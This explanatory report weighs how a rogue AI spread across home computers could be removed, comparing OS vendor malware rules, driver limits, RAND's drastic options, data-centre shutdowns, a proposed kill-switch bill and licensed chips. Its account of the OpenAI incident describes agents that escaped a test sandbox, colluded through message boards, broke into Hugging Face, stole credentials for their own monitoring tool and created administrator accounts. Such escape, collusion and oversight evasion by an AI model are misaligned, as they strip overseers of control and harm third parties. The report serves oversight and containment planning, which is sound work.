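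Releasing a fix is also risky, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave 21 Windows kernel fixes to the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. It turned eight of them into working attacks that took full control of a PC, at an average cost of about $2,000. It would have finished all eight before any enrolled device received the patch on the Autopatch schedule.

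Open-weight models can also turn security fixes into attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A rogue AI could therefore use a vendor's fix to work out how to get into every machine that had not installed it. This gives the vendor another reason to shorten its staged rollout in an emergency.

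### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a rogue AI runs on 1,000,000 home computers, which are its hosts. The vendor can reach 80 percent of them, and its rule recognizes the AI on 90 percent of those. That makes 720,000 targets and leaves 280,000 hosts that the rule will never clean. Each day, half of the remaining targets check in, receive the rule and lose the AI. After t days the number of hosts is

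N(t) = 280,000 + 720,000 × 0.5^t

After a week, 0.5^7 of the targets remain, or about 5,600, so the AI still has about 286,000 hosts. After a month it has almost exactly 280,000, and the number never falls below that.

Faster delivery would make little difference to the final result. If every target checked in on the first day, 280,000 hosts would still remain. Better recognition would help more, since a rule that caught 99 percent instead of 90 would leave 208,000. With the original rule, reaching 90 percent of the hosts instead of 80 would leave 190,000.

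The calculation so far leaves out any spreading by the AI. Now suppose that after the first week the surviving copies change enough for the rule to miss them, the cleaned computers still have their old weaknesses, and the AI doubles its hosts every week. Growing from 286,000 hosts back to 1,000,000, a 3.5-fold increase, then takes log₂ 3.5 ≈ 1.8 doublings, or about 13 days.

A fix would slow the AI's spread. Suppose the vendor can also reach 80 percent of the computers the AI tries to enter, and the AI's growth rate is proportional to the share of its attempts that succeed. If a fix closes every route into those computers, only the attempts on the other 20 percent still work, and the doubling time becomes five times as long.

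| Effect of the fix | Share of earlier successes that remain | Time to double | Time to regain 1,000,000 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 100% | 7 days | 13 days |
| Blocks half the attempts on reachable computers | 60% | 12 days | 21 days |
| Blocks all attempts on reachable computers | 20% | 35 days | 63 days |
| Blocks all attempts on all computers | 0% | Never | Never |

The vendor would have time to write several new rules in the 63 days, and the AI would also have to find enough unreachable computers to spread to. For an adaptive worm, the 60 percent row is more realistic than the 20 percent row, because the vendor would probably close some routes and miss others.

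A delay before the first rule would also leave the AI on more computers. If the vendor took an extra week to notice the AI, it would face two million hosts instead of one million, and the same rule would leave 560,000. Even if the AI stopped spreading completely and the 280,000 computers were cleaned at Conficker's median rate, about 175,000 would still have it a year later.

### Confirming that the AI has gone

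A vendor gets no report from a machine its scanner never reached, and an AI that controls a machine may be able to falsify that machine's report. An AI that runs entirely on the owner's PC might not contact any outside address, so researchers could not count its hosts the way they counted Conficker's.

An AI might also store dormant copies on consumer devices and start running again if authorities lifted restrictions on it too early. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing an AI, which means stopping it from operating freely, from neutralizing it, which means eliminating it before anyone lifts the restrictions.

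Malware rules have an advantage over harsher measures because Apple or Microsoft can easily leave a rule in place for years, while a country can't keep its networks switched off for long. If a dormant copy of the AI system came back in its old form, it would match the rule on any machine that still received the rule.

### People who want to run the AI

Everything so far assumes that the owner would want the AI removed. But some people might run a rogue AI deliberately, because it paid them, they sympathized with it, or they were curious. These owners can turn off the vendor's protections or put the AI back after the vendor removes it. In the worked example, their machines would be among the 280,000 from the start.

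A vendor would also have less justification for removing an AI that the owner knowingly installed. With DroidDream, Google was protecting owners from software they had not knowingly chosen. Here the vendor would be protecting other people from the owner's choice, and might reasonably wait for a court or government to tell it to act. Police would then have to find the owner, as they would whenever someone uses a home computer to cause harm.

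Vendors' ordinary protections would still stop some people, since many give up when software becomes inconvenient to install. But people who run AI models at home tend to know more about computers than most.

### Graphics drivers as a control point

On a typical gaming PC, an AI model reaches the GPU through the graphics driver, which usually comes from Nvidia, AMD or Intel. These companies update their drivers regularly and could in principle use them to detect, slow down or block AI models. Nvidia matters most because it makes the large majority of separate graphics cards. It also supplies drivers for Linux, so it has software on some machines that Apple, Google and Microsoft can't update. On Macs with Apple's own processors, Apple supplies the graphics driver as part of macOS, so the driver doesn't give another company control.

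Nvidia has already used a driver to restrict one kind of calculation. In 2021 it wanted to keep a new card, the RTX 3060, available to gamers, so it designed the card and its driver to detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and halve the mining speed. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit on some cards. In 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards.

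AI would be harder to restrict selectively than Ethereum mining, which used one distinctive algorithm. A GPU driver might be able to detect a language model running, but the calculations are much the same whether the model is helping with homework or attacking other computers. Many games also use small AI models to sharpen their images. A general limit on AI would therefore affect millions of lawful users, and might make sense only as a short emergency measure.

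Owners can also keep an old driver. Microsoft could add old versions to its driver blocklist, but anyone still using them would lose most of their graphics performance until they installed a new one. Smaller models can run on the main processor without the graphics driver, though more slowly. Nvidia has opposed remote controls of this kind, saying in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them.

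### Three drastic alternatives

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the US research organization RAND, assesses three responses to an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. Vermeer chose options that might work globally and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

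The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many computers, and nobody can predict how many would fail. The pulse could also wreck the power grids people would need to respond, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. Vermeer concludes this may not be a viable option.

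The second is to shut down the internet, by interfering with the systems that direct traffic or look up addresses, or by disconnecting the main exchange points and undersea cables. The internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is probably infeasible. A partial one would do enormous economic harm, and a capable AI might find ways around it. Even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. Vendors would have to deliver their rules and fixes before the shutdown, because it would cut them off from the devices they needed to clean.

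The third option is to fight the AI with other AI. One kind of tool would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another, which Vermeer calls a hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue AI and delete it. Its makers could run it in whole data centers, which would give it an advantage over a rogue AI limited to stolen computers. Vermeer thinks both kinds of tool are more likely to work than the other options, but they don't exist yet, and people might lose control of them too.

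Vermeer does not discuss vendor updates, security patches or app stores. The only revocation in the paper is of certificates for directing internet traffic. The omission is surprising because a hunter/killer AI would first have to break into each computer, whereas Microsoft and Apple already have software with the necessary access on most PCs and Macs. Vendors' powers come close to meeting the paper's criteria, as they work in almost every country and an American company can use them within a day. One reason to leave them out might be that the government would need the companies' cooperation to use them. Vermeer does call for research into other options, and for governments to plan and coordinate before a crisis.

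### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND also asked people with government experience what they would do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that began in spring 2025. In each, current and former officials, analysts or a mixture of them played the president's senior national security advisers for two hours. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were behind the attack and spreading worldwide.

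In all four exercises, the players wanted to shut down the infected systems without shutting down everything else. They thought the US government's current ability to do this was poor. The government would need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make, sell and operate the machines, and the players were unsure how this would work. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines in case the AI had taken over the software. In two exercises, players worried about how these switches would affect security and civil rights.

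Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the AI had spread as far as the scenario described. They wanted an advance plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. They also wanted a quick way to find out who was responsible, because an attack by China would call for a very different response from an attack by a rogue AI. They would want China's help against a rogue AI.

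These are the opinions of a few dozen people about an invented crisis, and Smith and colleagues present them as a first look at the problem. The players were also thinking mainly about robots, vehicles and infrastructure, which have far more makers than operating systems do. For PCs and phones, a government could start by agreeing with three American companies on what evidence they would need before acting, who could ask them to act, and how they would test an emergency rule.

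## Comparison with shutting down AI in data centers

An AI running in a data center is easier to stop than one running on home computers. The company that operates the data center controls the machines and their software, and it can send someone to unplug them.

### What a data center operator can do

The mildest step is to stop the programs that run the model and leave the rest of the data center working. The operator can also cancel the accounts, passwords and access keys the AI has been using, so that it can't log in to other systems. If that isn't enough, staff can disconnect the affected servers from the network, which keeps the AI from copying itself elsewhere or sending commands. Finally, a technician can enter the building and cut the power by opening a circuit breaker by hand. A capable AI can't stop this last step, though it might interfere with the software that carries out the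 earlier ones.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, call shutting down an AI "relatively technically straightforward" as long as it is only in data centers. They think stopping an AI that had spread across personal computers would be much harder, and they aren't sure it is possible. For that case they suggest research into electromagnetic weapons, cyberweapons and cutting off parts of the electrical grid. Neither their paper nor Vermeer's RAND paper mentions operating system updates.

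At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says it did this "within hours". The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

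No device vendor has matched that speed and completeness. But Anthropic was switching off a service whose location it knew, and nothing was trying to prevent the shutdown.

### Who owns the computers

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It converts different chips into a common unit, based on how many calculations each can do per second. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

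The company using a chip often doesn't own it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mostly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half.

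If a developer that rents servers refuses to stop its model, or has lost control of its own systems, the cloud company can cancel its account or cut power to the servers. But a cloud company doesn't necessarily know what its customers are running, so an AI that rented servers under a false name could look like any other customer until someone complained.

The remaining 29 percent of the world's AI computing power belongs to other owners, some of them in China. Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese computing power excludes smuggled chips. A rogue AI would need only a tiny part of that computing power, since the worm Guan and colleagues tested ran its model on a single GPU. Concentrated ownership therefore helps most against an AI that needs thousands of chips or is still on its developer's servers.

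### How OpenAI stopped its escaped agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives enough detail to check how well an unplanned data center shutdown works.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The models worked as agents in isolated containers in OpenAI's research environment. They had no direct access to the internet, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI hosted itself. A model that OpenAI used only for internal research carried out most of the later attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, played a smaller part.

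No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They left one another messages in Artifactory and found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. They first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and within 13 hours they had administrative access to several of the company's server clusters.

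OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they knew about, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

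The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI's next alert came eleven and a half days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, almost eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The alert concerned their activity inside OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI did not connect it with Hugging Face until the following day. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own servers and announced it publicly, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement.

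OpenAI began stopping the test runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's secrets store. These included credentials for the security monitoring tool that had sent the alert. The agents had also taken full control of a server and created a new administrator account.

Over the next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories the agents had used for messages, and cut the test environment's outbound connections. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving this family of research models by 23 July, but it later found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July. It also restricted access to the models' parameters. OpenAI did not report needing to cut power or send anyone into a building.

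The agents had sent commands to other companies' computers, but OpenAI does not report that any model copied its own parameters there. The script the agents left on Hugging Face's servers checked for new instructions every five seconds and could do little without them. OpenAI could therefore stop the agents by stopping the models on its own systems. If a model had copied its parameters to the other companies' computers, OpenAI would have had to ask each company to find and remove the copy.

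The incident weakens the case for data center control mainly because detection failed. OpenAI owned the test and had monitoring tools in place but still missed what the agents were doing, partly because the people who saw the early signs did not recognize their importance. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Staff are now supposed to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI is also developing a tool to halt tests of a given kind across the company.

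### The two kinds of control compared

| | AI in data centers | AI on consumer devices |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | All of an operator's own servers, but no copies elsewhere | Most Windows PCs, Macs and certified Android phones, but not Linux computers, uncertified devices or those cut off from the vendor |
| Speed | Hours for a known service; OpenAI took ten days to stop the last version of its research model | About a day for a malware rule, and days or weeks for an update |
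| Precision | One model, account or server | Any program that matches the rule, including lawful ones |
| Resistance to evasion | High while the AI is in the building, because staff can cut the power | Low if the AI or the owner controls the machine |
| Safety from capture | An intruder can reach one company's servers | An intruder can reach every device that uses the channel |
| Collateral harm | Customers lose a service, which the operator can switch back on | Owners may lose files or working computers |
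| Decision-makers | Usually the developer and one or more cloud companies | Three American vendors, Chinese manufacturers, Linux publishers and the owners |

The data center operator's largest advantage is precision. It assigns each program to a server and an account, so it can look up where a model is running. A device vendor has to recognize the AI from the outside, among millions of machines that may hold the same model for a lawful purpose. Even so, the June order shows that a data center shutdown can be imprecise. Anthropic could switch off two models and leave its others running, but it could not separate the foreign users from the rest, and by its own account the models had reached hundreds of millions of people.

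Mistakes are also easier to reverse in a data center. Anthropic restored its models to everyone within a day of getting permission. After CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, people had to repair many of the 8.5 million affected computers by hand. Cutting a data center's power is riskier than stopping a program, because it can interrupt services for hospitals, banks and other customers that use the same building, and it may destroy evidence of what the AI did.

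The main risk of capture in a data center is that the AI itself gains control of the management software. OpenAI's agents came close to this on 19 July, when they gained administrator rights over a cluster of the company's servers. An AI with that control could hide its programs or create new accounts faster than staff delete them, but it would still depend on the building's electricity. An attacker who took over Microsoft's update channel, by contrast, could run code on perhaps a billion PCs in private homes and offices, and no single company could turn those PCs off.

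A government can also misuse either kind of control. The June order led to the worldwide withdrawal of a major product, which required only the government and an unwilling Anthropic. Rozenshtein found the order's legal basis plausible but noted that the facts were in dispute. The government said a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards could produce a cyberweapon. Anthropic said the method had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. The government had not published its legal reasoning, and the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern.

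### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, has argued that the June order showed the government improvising with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to give the government a tool designed for such emergencies, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office.

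The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) published by Lieu's office is dated 13 July. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through an online service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary of homeland security would update these definitions every year. Anyone who runs or shares a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use is exempt.

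Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The secretary could order them to do so after determining that one of four things had happened:

- someone or something had sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system had done something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
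- the system had concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system had pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but this would not suspend the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and confirm its compliance, which the government would verify.

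All four triggers exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it is unclear whether the bill would have applied to the Hugging Face incident, which began in a structured test and continued on the servers of a company that had not agreed to take part. The bill might also not have applied because its definition of a covered company refers to technology the company offers to others, and the model mainly responsible was never on sale. These are inferences from the wording, which the courts or the secretary might read more broadly.

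The bill doesn't mention copies of a model on other people's computers. A developer could be told to "shut down such technology", but it has no technical means of shutting down a stolen or downloaded copy. When updating the definitions, the secretary must consider how developers release their models' parameters, among other factors. This could bring more open-weight developers under the law without giving them a way to recall downloaded copies.

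The bill also doesn't mention operating systems, app stores or updates. It would probably cover Google and Microsoft because of the AI services they sell. The secretary could then order Microsoft to stop its own model, but the text doesn't let the secretary order Microsoft to use Windows Update against someone else's model. The bill would not fill the gap in emergency powers over device vendors.

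The bill was still in committee in late August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Rep. Ted Lieu said that month that he wanted it passed in 2026 because "advanced closed-weight models" were already breaking into other companies' systems (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, Lieu's office, 2026). His bill could best control closed-weight models, whose parameters the developer keeps to itself. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

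### Chips that need a renewable license

A shutdown order does not stop chips whose owner ignores it or whose location nobody knows. Several researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone regularly approves their use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a license that would act as a temporary password for a set amount of computing, after which the chip would shut down or slow down.

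Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how to build this into the chip itself. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each control some simple operation that the chip can't do without. A block goes through the following steps:

1. When the chip is switched on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and its part of the chip does not work.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever issues licenses.
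3. The issuer signs a license for that number with a secret key and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into the chip and, if it is valid, increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working until it gets another license.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old license, as it does when Apple authorizes an iOS installation. But an iPhone needs approval only to install an operating system, whereas one of Petrie's chips would need it to keep running. An offline chip would therefore stop for lack of a license, without having to receive a shutdown message.

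The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, and Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion. Ten thousand blocks would use

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005

or 0.5 percent of the chip. To use the chip without a license, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

A license system would stop a chip more slowly than an off switch. Petrie suggests that licenses should last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop lawful users. A rogue AI could therefore keep computing until its last license ran out. Because the allowance falls only when the chip does work, the AI might also save some of it for later, as long as the power stayed on.

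Petrie's design would apply only to future chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a quicker version that uses firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. It estimates that existing AI chips could support licensing within a year if they had certain common security features, which the H100 appears to have. Petrie warns that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat firmware by finding a single weak point.

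Both proposals concern the specialized chips in data centers. They would not stop a model running on a gaming card unless governments extended licensing to home computers. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt home computers, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous AI comes to need very little computing power. Petrie's main aim is to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, and a determined attacker might still unlock a few.

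### Nvidia's objection and the reply

Nvidia opposes any such control. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who found a way to use one could disable equipment everywhere. The company points out that its processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centers. It compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. The government could unlock the encryption with keys held in reserve, and researchers found serious flaws in the chip.

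Nvidia also rejects a comparison with the remote wipe feature on smartphones. It argues that owners choose whether to use remote wipe and control it themselves, whereas they could never remove a switch built into the chip.

Petrie's design addresses some of this. It could require several independent parties to cooperate to issue a license, and different batches of chips could use different keys. Someone who stole a license key could let chips run without permission, but would not gain control of what they computed. Losing the keys would be worse for owners, because the chips would stop for good if someone destroyed every copy. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

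Nvidia's comparison with smartphones is also incomplete. Apple and Google have deleted software from people's devices without asking them, and owners of ordinary iPhones can't remove Apple's control over what runs. Billions of people already use products with a built-in power of the kind Nvidia calls unacceptable, though this doesn't show that the power is safe. Flame and SolarWinds support Nvidia's view that attackers will look for such a control and sometimes find a way to use it. Which government would issue the licenses is a political question that can't be settled by technical design, and it matters a great deal to buyers in other countries.

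### The case that vendors have comparable leverage

Neither Barnett and colleagues nor Vermeer compares vendors' powers with data center shutdowns, so the arguments in favor are inferences from the evidence on each.

The number of companies involved is similar. Five own most of the world's AI computing power, and three supply the operating systems for most PCs and phones. Google and Microsoft are in both groups. A government that had persuaded Microsoft to stop a model in its data centers would already be in contact with Microsoft, which could also send a malware rule to Windows PCs.

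Once an AI has left the data center, vendors also have a more useful power than the data center's operator. The operator controls only its own servers, but a vendor already has software on people's devices and would not need drastic measures like those Vermeer assessed. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for monitoring or restricting consumer computers as low in readiness, the grade for ideas that lack a working prototype. That rating seems too pessimistic about delivering such controls, since XProtect, Play Protect and Defender work every day, though it may be fair for the task of recognizing an AI.

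Detection is not a reason to dismiss vendors either. OpenAI failed for weeks to understand what was happening in its own test. Microsoft might do no worse, since it would have reports from a very large number of PCs and some of their owners would complain.

### The case that they do not

Barnett and colleagues mainly argue that an AI confined to data centers is in places that people can find and switch off. Again by inference, this is less true of devices. If software fails in a data center, the operator can still use the circuit breaker. Microsoft has no equivalent when its software on a PC stops responding. It can't send a technician to the owner's house, and it may not know that the PC exists.

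The owner's willingness to cooperate also matters. A cloud company has a business to protect, so it usually obeys a shutdown order, as Anthropic did despite objecting. An owner who deliberately runs a rogue AI at home lacks that reason to cooperate.

In the hypothetical example of an AI on a million home computers, the vendor's rule never removed it from 280,000 of them, and the remaining copies could spread again. Losing 72 percent of its computers would still greatly weaken the AI and might give governments time to find the rest. But if the AI ran only on one company's servers and had not copied itself elsewhere, cutting the power there would stop it completely.
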